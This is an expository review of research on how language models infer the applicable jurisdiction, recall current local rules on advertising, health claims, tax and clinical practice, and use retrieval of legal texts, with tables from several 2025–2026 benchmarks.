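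## How a model decides which country's rules apply

A model that infers the wrong jurisdiction can give a fluent, confident answer written for the wrong country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) cites a magazine report that Canadian accountants were correcting AI-generated guidance during the 2026 tax season because it applied American tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

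### Whose law counts

Guessing where the user is may not be enough, because some rules depend on who is speaking and others on where the customer is. FINRA's rules bind its member firms, so a model drafting for an American broker has to consider them wherever the reader lives. The EU's rules on health claims cover food supplied to consumers in the EU, even if the maker is in Ohio, and Britain's restrictions on financial promotions apply to a message from abroad if it is capable of having an effect in the UK. A regulator may also act because of where somebody read the text, as Pennsylvania did against Character.AI's Californian developer.

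A single web page can fall under several of these laws. For example, a shop in Dublin might sell vitamin capsules from one English-language page and deliver to Belfast, Leeds and Boston. The EU's list of authorised claims governs sales in Dublin and Belfast, the British register governs sales in Leeds, and American supplement rules govern sales in Boston. The shop might be able to show each customer a different page, but the request "write our product page" doesn't give a model enough information to determine that three versions are needed.

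Not every website falls under every country's law. In the joined cases *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice considered when a trader "directs" its activity to consumers in another member state. It held that a trader doesn't do this just by having a website that consumers there can open. Better evidence includes a foreign language or currency, an international dialling code, or a domain name from outside the trader's own country. The cases were about which courts may hear disputes over consumer contracts, not about advertising rules, but the court's list overlaps heavily with the clues available to a model.

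### Clues to the place

The most obvious clue is a place the user states, but it may be the wrong one. "I run a skincare brand in Toronto" gives the seller's location, but the customers may all be in Ohio.

The language of a question only partly narrows the choice of country. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues note in *Location Not Found* (2026) that French is an official language of 29 countries. They asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, on subjects such as the emergency phone number and the legal drinking age, without naming a country. Other countries sometimes share the American answer, so it should have appeared in 26 per cent of non-English responses by coincidence, but it appeared in 50 per cent. Most often the models gave it alongside a correct local answer, but in 6.5 per cent of responses they gave it instead of the local answer.

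Models don't treat all speakers of a shared language equally either. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models gave too few answers for South Africa, New Zealand and Australia in English, and for Honduras and Bolivia in Spanish. Countries with more speakers were generally better represented. A Honduran shopkeeper who writes in Spanish may therefore get Mexican or American rules.

Spelling and currency can also leave the country unclear. "Colour" makes the United States unlikely but leaves Britain, Ireland, Australia and India, among others. A dollar sign could be American, Canadian, Australian or Singaporean. The name of an agency or public programme can mislead too. The Philippines, Thailand and Ghana each have an FDA, and both Australia and the United States have a health insurance programme called Medicare. A user may also mention an agency only because they copied a competitor's label.

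A model can identify a country very well from several weak clues, but it may not use that knowledge when it responds. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, built conversations containing clues such as a French shop's name or a local phone number format. Models named the right country about 80 per cent of the time with one clue and almost always with two. But when the same models had to describe something in a picture, such as a temperature or a price, they often used another country's units.

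Instructing the models to infer the user's background before answering largely closed the gap, except in the smaller models. Miao and colleagues tested units and currencies, not law, so their result applies only loosely to legal rules. Still, it would be easy to tell a drafting model to name the country before it writes the copy, which would also let the user correct a bad guess.

Other clues reach the model without the user typing them. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may estimate a user's location from their IP address to provide local results. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location* describes a similar use of the IP address, at the level of a city or region, for features such as web search. DuckDuckGo gives the models in its chat service the user's time zone and preferred units. These clues all describe the user, who may be writing for readers in another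 country, as when a copywriter in Manila writes for a shop in Texas.

Sometimes the software supplies a location that nobody has checked. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that GPT-5.5 placed the user in the United States once the request included the web search tool, even though the developer had given no location. When the developer asked where this answer came from, the model quoted a line from its instructions that gave the United States as the user's estimated location. Someone replied that this behaviour was expected and recommended that developers set the location themselves. This developer didn't know where the users were, but found that sending a location setting with no country removed the default.

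The system prompt is probably the best place to name the country when the operator, the company deploying the model, knows it. A German pharmacy chain can write "all copy is for products sold in Germany", which settles most cases unless the chain also starts delivering to another country, such as Austria. A general writing tool with customers all over the world can't name a single country in this way.

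### What models assume without a clue

Wang and Suresh tested how models respond when a prompt's language is the only clue to the country. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies. A bilingual researcher produced each prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese. Seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, answered every prompt three times: with no added system prompt, with a request for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and with an instruction to "give only one answer".

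This produced 2,520 responses. One bilingual annotator labelled each response by the country whose rules it mainly used, without seeing which model had written it. The labels were the United States, China, another single place, several places, no particular place, and refusal or irrelevant answer.

With no added system prompt, 37 per cent of the American models' responses and 44 per cent of the Chinese models' relied on one country's rules. These shares rose to 76 and 72 per cent when a system prompt required a single answer, even though it gave no information about the user's location. With that system prompt, 74.5 per cent of responses to English prompts assumed American rules and 53.3 per cent of responses to Chinese prompts assumed China's. Most of the other responses to Chinese prompts stayed general.

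This is worrying for advertising copy, because a label or slogan usually has room for only one claim, while a chatbot explaining unemployment insurance can compare three countries in a paragraph. A request for copy is therefore probably closer to the single-answer condition than to an ordinary question. The audit didn't test this, since none of its prompts asked for a draft.

The language of the prompt had more effect than the developer's nationality on which country's rules a model assumed. Under the single-answer prompt, Chinese models assumed American rules in 81.1 per cent of their responses to English, compared with 69.6 per cent for American models. For all seven models and all three system prompts, American rules were more common in responses to English and Chinese rules were more common in responses to Chinese. Wang and Suresh counted how often each model used the rules of its developer's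 own country, and the rates below combine the three system prompts.

| Model | Rules counted | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | American | 43.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | American | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | American | 53.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American | 49.4% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Chinese | 6.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Chinese | 0.0% | 37.8% |
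| Qwen3.5 9B | Chinese | 3.3% | 68.3% |

For American models under the single-answer prompt, Chinese input raised the share of answers using China's rules by 57.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval 20.4 to 84.6). The interval is wide, as one would expect from four models that differ a good deal, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

The labels look fairly reliable. A second bilingual coder independently labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 83.3 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and is 1 when two coders agree completely, was 0.78 for the six labels and 0.72 for the simpler choice between one country's rules and anything else. But the coders had no separate label for asking the user which country they meant, so the results don't show how often a model gave this response, the most useful one.

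The audit has other limits. People seldom send a chatbot a bare noun phrase, and a real question usually contains more clues. The audit covers only two languages, and a provider may add hidden instructions about location to models that researchers reach through its API. Wang and Suresh therefore don't claim to have isolated the effect of language or to know whether it comes from pretraining, later training or something the provider adds. The audit also had no users, and an American default would be right for an American user but wrong for a Canadian one, so the figures count the models' assumptions without showing which were mistaken.

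### American defaults in answers to real questions

In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in answers to English questions that real users had asked chatbots. Under their rubric, the judge first looks for an explicit sign of the country in the question, such as a state's name or an American tax form. If there is none, the judge looks for American defaults in the answer, such as presenting the FDA or the tax authority as the main authority, treating a dollar limit as universal, or applying American employment law without saying so. The answer fails if it contains such a default and neither clearly warns that the information is American nor tells the user to check local rules.

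When asked "Do government agencies hire appraisal trainees?", one model answered yes and listed the American tax authority, the Army Corps of Engineers and county assessors' offices. The list may be accurate, but the answer failed because the person asking had not said they lived in the United States.

The table gives failure rates for factual questions, which a single source can answer, and analytical ones, which need comparison or judgement. Ceron and colleagues ran three of the models with and without web search.

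| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.0% | – | 10.2% | – |

With search, the failure rate fell only for Gemini, and it rose for GPT-5.4 and Claude. The significance test looked only for reductions, so we don't know whether these increases were due to chance. A hidden American location, like the one the developer found in OpenAI's search tool, could explain part of the increase for GPT-5.4, but Ceron and colleagues did not examine this.

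These rates are much lower than those in the audit by Wang and Suresh, but the two sets of rates aren't comparable. Many of the real questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have the same answer everywhere, so they are easy to pass. An answer about American law also passes if it includes a clear warning, but it would still count as American in the audit.

I would put little weight on the exact numbers, or on small differences between models. -->

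## What models recall of local rules without help

After a model picks a country, it still has to recall that country's current rule. Researchers have tested this by naming the place in the question, leaving out the text of the rule and checking the answer against an official source. None of these tests is only about restricted terms, but one, on Australian clinical rules, includes a question about advertising.

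### Twenty-eight models on Australian clinical rules

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about rules that Australian clinicians must follow. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote the questions from official schedules and guidelines. They cover, for example, which medicines the government subsidises, which services a doctor may bill together, who qualifies for a funded vaccine, and what the health regulator, Ahpra, requires. The system prompt told each model to answer "strictly as the Australian rules stand", so no model had to infer the jurisdiction.

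Each model answered every question twice, once with the question alone (the blind condition) and once with the clause from which Epstein had written the answer added (the rule-supplied condition). A question answered wrongly blind but correctly with the clause is a recall failure, and one answered wrongly both times is an application failure, which Epstein calls a reasoning failure.

The models filled in a form, and a program marked an answer correct only if every field matched the key exactly. This avoids using another model as judge, but at first it also penalised correct answers that were worded differently, such as "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb". Epstein rewrote eleven such questions as multiple choice. Rewriting nine of them cut the application failures from 168 to 77, partly because the marking became fairer and perhaps partly because choosing from a list is easier.

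The form also let a model decline to answer. Epstein calls a wrong answer a "confident error" if the model did not decline. The table shows eight of the 28 models, including the most and least accurate.

| Model | Right blind | 95% interval | Confident errors | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92.7% | 87.1–96.0% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.1% | 79.4–90.9% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
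| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.9% | 76.9–89.1% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 72.0–85.5% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | 53.4–69.5% | 23.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.7% | 46.4–62.8% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| Mistral Small | 53.3% | 45.0–61.4% | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.5% | 43.1–59.7% | 47.8% | 0.7% |

The two Claude 5.5 models ran through a subscription service whose settings Epstein could not fully control, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the rest.

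Claude Haiku 5.5 and Mistral Small were right about equally often, but Mistral Small made nearly twice as many confident errors because it never declined to answer. This difference may matter more than accuracy to someone drafting a label, because a declined answer prompts somebody to check the rule, while a confident error can be printed unchecked.

Even the best model's result is inconclusive, because the interval for GPT-6 Astra Pro includes both of the pass marks Epstein used. Epstein originally planned to test whether the leading model clears 90 per cent, then raised the mark to 95 per cent after seeing early results.

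Epstein compared the two conditions after leaving out a few unsuitable questions and cases where the model declined to answer without the clause. Of the remaining 3,398 pairs of answers, 791 contained at least one error. Recall failures made up 684 of these, or 86 per cent (95 per cent interval 78 to 94). Another 81 were application failures, and in the other 26 the model was right without the clause but wrong with it. Every model answered at least 90 per cent of the compared questions correctly when given the clause.

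Some clauses contained the answer word for word, which makes the second condition partly a reading test. The share of recall failures was 92 per cent on questions where the clause gave away a number or phrase, but still 81 per cent on the others. The count of application failures is less reliable, because they made up only 2.4 per cent of all pairs, and 2.8 per cent of one model's results changed when Epstein ran it twice.

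At least one of the application failures looks real, though. The governing clause allowed an exception with the words "unless there are exceptional circumstances", but 13 of the 28 models answered that no exception applied. Rules on wording often contain conditions like this, so giving a model the text won't fix every error.

### Patient testimonials on a clinic website

In the advertising question, a general practice plans to publish three genuine, unpaid Google reviews online under the heading "What our patients say". The reviews praise a named doctor. The model has to say whether Australian law permits this and give the maximum penalty for an individual. The law does not permit it, and the maximum penalty is $60,000. Without the clause, 12 of the 28 models answered correctly. All 28 did when they were given the clause.

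A model had to get both parts right, and Epstein doesn't report which part the other 16 missed. A model that rejected the reviews but gave the wrong penalty scored the same as one that approved them, even though its answer would have kept the practice within the law. Anywhere from 12 to 28 models may therefore have rejected the reviews.

The penalty figure may be wrong, because a model could have learned an outdated one from the regulator, Ahpra. According to a notice in Ahpra's *Guidelines for advertising a regulated health service*, a 2022 amendment raised the maximum from $5,000 to $60,000. Further down the same page, the guidelines still give $5,000, because Ahpra plans to update them only at their next review.

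The clause also made the second condition easy, since it bans "testimonials or purported testimonials" and states the penalty. Harder cases depend on who controls the text. According to Ahpra, patients may discuss their experiences on forums outside the clinic's control, but a clinic counts as the advertiser if it can change or remove what others publish. A patient's praise on an independent forum is lawful, but the same praise on a page where the clinic can delete comments may not be. Epstein's question doesn't test whether a model can distinguish these two cases.

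Only 13 of the benchmark's 142 questions concern Ahpra's rules, and the models answered 77.7 per cent of these correctly without help. More than a third of the questions concern billing. The results are good evidence that current models often fail to recall precise local rules, but they don't establish an accuracy rate for advertising rules.

### Stale, foreign and invented rules

A model that fails to recall the current local rule may instead produce a stale rule (one that used to apply), a foreign rule (one from somewhere else) or an invented rule (one that applies nowhere). The failure alone does not show which. In advertising, a model using a stale rule might write "cosmetic surgeon" in an Australian general practitioner's biography, although Australia now lets doctors call themselves "surgeon" only if they hold specialist registration in surgery, obstetrics and gynaecology, or ophthalmology.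 A model using a foreign rule might put an American structure/function claim on a French label, and one using an invented rule might add a disclaimer that no country requires.

Epstein classified wrong answers from the first ten models, tested in July 2026. Of 571 wrong blind answers, Epstein could classify 153:

| Kind of wrong answer | Share of the 153 |
|---|---|
| Superseded Australian rule | 66% |
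| Another country's rule | 22% |
| Found in no rule | 12% |

These shares leave out almost three-quarters of the wrong answers, so they may not hold for the rest.

Models can err by recalling an outdated rule or another country's rule. When asked without help about a recently changed vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, all 28 models were wrong, and 25 gave the earlier Australian rule. When asked about an ear infection guideline for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children, eight models gave an antibiotic dose from another country's guidance. The system prompt had named Australia and told the models not to answer from practice elsewhere, so naming the country does not reliably stop them from using foreign rules.

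The Norwegian benchmark *norregel* (Nicolaysen, 2026) found a different mix of errors. It tests recall of 880 numbers in Norwegian law, such as tax rates and benefit amounts, each on a stated date. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right value for 46.7 per cent and an outdated one for only 6.5 per cent. Nearly all its other wrong answers were also numbers, and 359 of those 408 appeared nowhere in the rule's recorded history. Some of the 359 may be real values from long ago, because the records don't go back to the beginning of every rule.

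The kind of question probably explains part of the difference. A question about a vaccine schedule has only a few plausible answers, and an old rule is often one of them. An amount in kroner could be almost anything. Opus 5.5 got 32.9 per cent of these amounts right, but 70.8 per cent of answers that were percentages. Some of Epstein's unclassified answers may also have been inventions.

Outdated rules are hard to distinguish from another place's rules because a wrong answer can match both. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two models for three income limits in Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, in every state and the District of Columbia. Each model answered all 153 questions twice. Repeated wrong answers matched another state's limit in 47 cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But many of these answers also matched the right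 state's own older limits, or the same limit calculated another way. Claude's answer for Oklahoma parents, 41 per cent of the poverty level, was both Iowa's current limit and Oklahoma's from 2018. After removing such cases, Feng attributed 25 of GPT's errors and ten of Claude's to another state's limit.

Models can also invent rules where none exist. Five of Epstein's questions concern points on which the immunisation guideline gives no directive, and 82 per cent of the answers to them gave one anyway. Five questions on one subject are too few to estimate a general rate. If models do the same with advertising rules, they might over-block by telling a client that an unregulated word legally needs approval.

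In Epstein's July run, all ten models made fewer errors with web search switched on and no clause supplied, scoring between 84 and 95 per cent. They improved even on questions for which the easiest answer to find online was old or foreign, though Epstein had expected search to do harm there. Epstein used an earlier version of the scoring for this run, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table of models.

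Outdated rules can also get into an answer key. One question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive antibiotics after rheumatic fever. Epstein took the answer, at least ten years, from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed the minimum to five years in 2020. Nineteen models were therefore marked wrong for giving the current rule, and eight were marked right for giving the old one. Epstein corrected the key in October 2026. No other clinician has yet reviewed the keys, and Epstein calculates that if two more of GPT-6 Astra Pro's answers marked correct turned out to be wrong, its whole interval would fall below 95 per cent.

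The same problem occurs in Thailand. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, found that an earlier version without dates was outdated within two years of release. A model that answers with a recently amended rule can score lower on such a test than one that answers with the old rule.

### Authorised health claims in 21 languages

Garg and Fetzer's study of health claims shows how models' answers vary with language. GPT-4o mini translated the claims, then each model judged every claim three times in each language, and the majority verdict counted. All 1,975 of the study's register claims were authorised, so it can't show whether a model knows which claims an authorised list leaves out.

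Accuracy was lower in Persian, Hindi, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish than in English. For Mistral and Phi-4, the two weakest models, it fell as languages became more distant from English, but it varied fairly little with distance for most of the others.

These figures measure only how often each model accepted authorised claims. A model that accepts nearly all of them might also accept nearly all the claims that the European Commission has rejected. The score in Persian may be lower because the models recall fewer authorised claims in that language, because they reject claims of any kind more often in it, or because the translations were worse.

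A claim judged "supported" may still be unlawful for a seller to use. In the EU, a claim with good evidence is unlawful if it isn't on the authorised list, and an authorised claim is lawful only on a food that meets the conditions of use. Garg and Fetzer gave the models the claim, the nutrient and the health relationship, but no product to check against those conditions.

Garg and Fetzer also tested models on 9,088 American public-health claims that journalists had labelled true or false. In the first version of the study, the six models got between 28 and 44 per cent of these wrong. Garg and Fetzer point out that these claims come from a much wider range of sources and often depend on changing guidance. But "yes" was also always the right answer in the earlier test and wasn't in this one, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the increase in errors came from that.

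*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models notice that something is missing. It tested three freely available models on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. Some questions asked which article contained a rule that is not in the law, and the prompt offered "no such article" as an answer. The models recognised the absence in 89.3 per cent of responses about the GDPR but only 50.0 per cent of those about the Saudi law.

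One trap concerned the Saudi deadline of 72 hours for reporting a data breach, which appears in the implementing regulations, not the law itself. In six of nine responses to traps of this type, models attributed the deadline to an article of the law. The sample is very small, and results for a data protection law may not apply to a register of food claims. Still, they suggest that models can sometimes identify a gap in a widely discussed text but are much worse at identifying one in an obscure text.

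### Los Angeles, London and Sydney in late 2024

In an older study, *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested whether the quality of legal information depends on where the user lives. They took 100 problems from an online legal advice forum, removed obvious local details, and set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. A quarter of the problems concerned housing, a quarter employment and a quarter family matters, and the rest were about crime and traffic. For each version, they asked for an answer, a supporting law and a summary of the relevant provision.

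The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the figures below are outdated and are weak evidence of how often current models fail. Each model answered every question ten times, and two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, shared the work of checking the most common response against the law. A summary that was mostly right but gave, for example, the wrong subsection counted as a minor hallucination, and one with more extensive errors counted as major.

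| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Only 0.5 per cent of the models' responses cited a law that didn't exist. The usual error was to cite a real law but give a non-existent section or a false summary. This is harder for a layperson to catch, because a quick search confirms that the law exists.

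For Sydney, the models most often cited Australia's Fair Work Act, a federal law, and 39.4 per cent of those 33 citations were wrong. The next most cited was the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, a state law, and all 32 citations were wrong. Health advertising in Australia falls under a national scheme, but many other restricted terms, such as "nutritionist" in Quebec, depend on state or provincial law.

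When a model answered the same question ten times, the more often its responses matched word for word, the less likely the most common response was to be wrong. A drafting tool could ask for a rule several times and refer it to a person if the responses differ, though a model that has thoroughly learned an old rule might repeat it word for word every time.

### Why recall fails

Curran and colleagues suggest that models know less about smaller places because less text exists about their laws. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million, and a larger population probably produces more law-firm pages, news stories and forum posts. This is a conjecture, since they couldn't inspect the training data. The forum problems may also have suited Los Angeles better, as the researchers had to remove American terms such as "DMV" (a vehicle licensing office).

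Alrajeh's results fit the conjecture. When asked which article governs a subject, the three models were right 94 to 100 per cent of the time for the GDPR but 6.5 to 40 per cent for the Saudi law. The language of the question made little difference, so the gap seems to come from how well the models had learned each law. The models were usually confident when wrong, giving 91 per cent of their false citations a confidence of at least 0.8 out of 1. For answerable questions about the Saudi law, 40 per cent of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one.

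Further training in a country's language may not be enough to fix this. The National Library of Norway made Borealis 2 by further training Google's Gemma 4. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model*, compared the two on 503 questions from the Norwegian benchmark. Both gave outdated values in 5.6 per cent of the answers that the scoring program could read. Borealis 2 answered 14 questions correctly and Gemma 4 answered 23, a difference that could be due to chance. Both models got most of the numbers completely wrong, so they had few old rules to confuse with new ones. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of the training.

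Old text is a further problem because it stays online after the law changes, usually without a warning. Ahpra's page has a notice above the old penalty, but a law firm's page, Mallesons' *lifting the ban on testimonials in advertising of health service*, still gives $5,000 as the "current" penalty. It also describes a bill that would have lifted the ban on testimonials. The ban is still in force. A model trained on that page could learn the wrong penalty and also that testimonials were about to become legal. On the day a rule changes, nearly everything written about it describes the old version, and that may take years to change.

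But models don't always favour the older version. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tested nine model configurations on cases under old and new versions of statutes. All nine scored above 70 per cent on cases under the new law and below 25 per cent on those under the old. Newer models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families had the same weakness. A plausible explanation is that a model tends to apply one version of a rule to every date. It may then check new copy against an expired rule, or apply a newer rule when a lawyer asks whether an advertisement from five years ago was lawful at the time.

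Similar rules in different places also make recall harder. Every American state has a Medicaid limit for pregnant women, so the name of the state may be the only part of the question that determines the answer. The same is true of "Can I call myself a psychologist in…?" Feng tested whether a model's correct answer for one state carries over into its answers for others, and found no significant effect. Only 35 states had a limit distinctive enough for the test, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Alrajeh's models showed no sign of applying a GDPR article number to the Saudi law in the 15 responses where this would have been most likely. Foreign rules clearly appear in answers, but the mechanism is still uncertain.

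A model can also give the right answer without knowing the current local rule, if the rule it does know happens to match. In 219 of the 880 Norwegian questions, the previous value was the same as the current one, so a model that recalled the old rule was still marked correct. Britain's register of health claims started as a copy of the EU's, so a model that knows only the EU entry for vitamin C will write a lawful label for Britain until the entry changes in one of the registers.

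## Looking the rule up: retrieval and its limits

Retrieval, the obvious remedy when a model fails to recall a rule, means searching a collection of documents at run time and adding the results to the model's prompt. In Epstein's tests of Australian clinical rules, giving models the governing clause corrected most wrong answers, and web search helped every model that had it. But Epstein supplied the exact clause behind each answer key, which a real product would have to find. Epstein did not test what happens when a product retrieves a neighbouring clause, an outdated one or nothing.

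A retrieval system has to decide to search, form a query, narrow the collection by place and date, rank what remains, read the best passages and apply them to the draft. Restricted wording can make it fail at any of these steps.

### Deciding to search and forming a query

When a user asks whether "probiotic" may appear on a Spanish label, a system can search for the answer to that legal question. But a user who wants cheerful text for a strawberry yoghurt lid has not asked a legal question, and the request may not even contain the word that needs checking, because the model might introduce "probiotic" itself while drafting.

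Some systems let the model choose when to search. *StrucChunk* (2026), a paper on searching legal documents, describes one called Self-RAG, which decides whether to search based on how complex the query is. This suits legal questions, since some need a single section and others a chain of cross-references. But a request for a slogan may need a search even though it is simple. In a safer design, the model would write a draft first, then extract each statement about the product and look it up. This requires a search for every claim, including many harmless ones. Tests of legal retrieval usually don't cover the extraction step, because they begin with a legal question or a case to judge.

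The query then has to connect advertising language with legal language. "Keeps your defences up" shares no important word with "contributes to the normal function of the immune system", so a keyword search will not link them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) faced the same gap in *PrivaCI-Bench*, a set of tests on privacy law, because a case names a particular company while the regulation uses a general term that it defines elsewhere. They used a dictionary database and GPT-4o to build a map of 8,993 social roles and 7,875 kinds of personal information. A similar map for advertising would have to link "defences", "sniffles" and a drawing of a shield to the immune system.

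A product can also use retrieval without basing its search on the text it is checking. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes an agent that scores French-language texts against thirteen Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international instruments, split into 847 passages. When the agent starts, it searches those passages once, with the query "what are the key points of this document?", and a model summarises the three closest matches. The agent then uses that summary to score every text, whether it concerns medicine exports or personal data.

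The agent classified all fifteen test texts correctly, scoring the lawful ones at least 0.90 out of 1 and the others at most 0.05. But the violations were obvious. In one, an invented state announces a total embargo on medicines, including essential ones for civilians, and a model could recognise the problem without reading any law. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault did not run the agent with retrieval switched off, so they do not credit retrieval with any of the result. Their separate check of the search engine was lenient because it counted a passage as relevant if it contained a keyword such as *droit* ("law" or "right"), which appears in most legal passages. Anyone buying a compliance checker "with retrieval" should ask whether it searches for each text it checks.

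### The wrong country's clause

Legislators often copy from each other, which makes legal texts hard to search. Great Britain's register of health claims started as a copy of the EU's, so a similarity search has little basis for ranking the British entry for vitamin C above the European one.

*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) calls this problem document-level retrieval mismatch and measures it as the share of top-ranked passages that come from a document other than the one containing the answer. In its tests, standard wording led the search towards passages from the wrong agreement. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that most retrieval systems for legal documents have this problem, and proposes attaching metadata to the passages. For wording rules, useful metadata would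 include the country, the type of product and who is allowed to speak.

If the model infers the wrong country, a strict country filter removes every applicable rule from the search, and nothing in the results can reveal the mistake. A looser search might return a few rules from the right country.

### The wrong version

Dates cause a similar problem, because a provision usually keeps its number when its content changes. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) studied this in French tax law. The article on corporation tax set a standard rate of 33⅓ per cent in 2018 and 25 per cent from 2022. Successive versions of an article often differ by a single number, so a search engine that compares meanings can hardly distinguish them.

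Cymbler and colleagues collected 32,436 versions of tax provisions, the oldest from 1938 and the latest due to take effect in 2031. They asked eleven models 209 questions about the law in force on a stated date. An answer had to give both the right article and the right value.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.0% |
| The current version of the right article | 2.7% |
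| Articles found by search, each in the version for that date | 98.3% |
| The right article in the version for that date | 99.1% |

The first two figures are low largely by design. Cymbler and colleagues dropped any question that a model had answered from memory in four attempts, and for 208 of the 209 questions the current text does not contain the right value. So 2.7 per cent is not an estimate of how often ordinary legal search fails. The 98.3 per cent is more informative, because the system had to find both the article and its version. But about 84 per cent of the questions mentioned the article number, which helped the system, and a request for a yoghurt label won't include that number.

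*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reached a similar result with 312 questions about statutes. Its system took a date from the question and searched only provisions valid on that date. It beat every baseline, and removing the date filter substantially reduced its accuracy. There was no significant difference between searching by similarity and searching through the table of contents.

Drafting new copy is easier than answering questions about old tax law, because a collection of current rules is usually enough. But some drafts must follow rules that are not yet in force. A label printed in August 2026 for sale that October had to take account of the EU's new restrictions on green claims, which member states were to apply from 27 September.

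*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* explains that the version of a rule in force when the events occurred generally governs, although a newer provision sometimes applies to earlier events, for example to fill a gap. A lawyer reviewing an old advertisement therefore usually needs the rules from when it ran. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) makes the same point about evidence. A court deciding whether a doctor was negligent may need the medical knowledge of the time, but a system that keeps only the newest sources would supply research that did not yet exist when the doctor acted. Similarly, a seller whose health claim had good support when the advertisement ran could be judged by later research.

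The current version of a rule can be hard to identify. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) notes that an amending law typically gives only the new wording, without the text it replaces, and that a later law can repeal an earlier one without saying so. A search through raw legislation may therefore return a provision that is no longer in force but isn't marked as such.

The paper also separates when a rule has legal effect from when the official system recorded it. Both matter for FINRA's exception for projected performance, whose first approval lasted only days. A compliance officer needs both dates to work out what the firm could have known on a particular day.

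*Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) proposes replacing similarity search with an exact lookup. A program supplies a provision's identifier and a date, and the lookup returns every version valid on that date. It can also reconstruct the record as it stood at an earlier time. It does not determine which version governs the case, so a person or a model still has to choose the right date.

### Ranking and reading the passages

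Ranking determines which few passages the model reads. If the search misses the relevant provision, a model that doesn't already know the rule has no other source for it. *StrucChunk*'s claim that no model can then answer correctly is slightly too strong, since a model may remember the provision.

An outdated rule can easily rank first on the open web, but web search helped Epstein's models even on questions where the old rule was the easiest to find. The models may have compared several pages, or searched again when the first results conflicted.

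A simple search through a fixed collection can do much worse. Li and colleagues asked models whether a privacy or AI law permitted a case, prohibited it or did not cover it. For retrieval, the model explained the case in legal terms, then BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, searched for relevant provisions. The table shows accuracy without and with retrieval. HIPAA is the American law on health information.

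| Model | HIPAA | GDPR | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.8% → 65.0% | 72.3% → 43.4% | 49.8% → 45.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.7% → 71.5% | 89.0% → 82.4% | 49.9% → 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% → 88.3% | 85.3% → 76.6% | 61.3% → 53.5% |

Retrieval improved all three models' performance on HIPAA but worsened it on the GDPR. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to irrelevant passages. In a separate test, they gave models the applicable provisions along with a breakdown of who was sharing what information with whom. The models were consistently more accurate than with the breakdown alone, so they could use the law when given the relevant provisions.

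The GDPR result may have another explanation. All the prohibited examples came from real enforcement cases, while the permitted ones were synthetic or came from company privacy policies. A model could score well by recognising the type of document, and a page of legal text might disrupt that shortcut. The three models are also small and old, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about current systems.

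*StrucChunk* describes a remedy called Corrective RAG, which assesses the retrieved passages and filters out poor ones before the model writes. This should catch passages on the wrong subject, but a repealed clause on the right subject would be much harder to catch because it looks like a good result.

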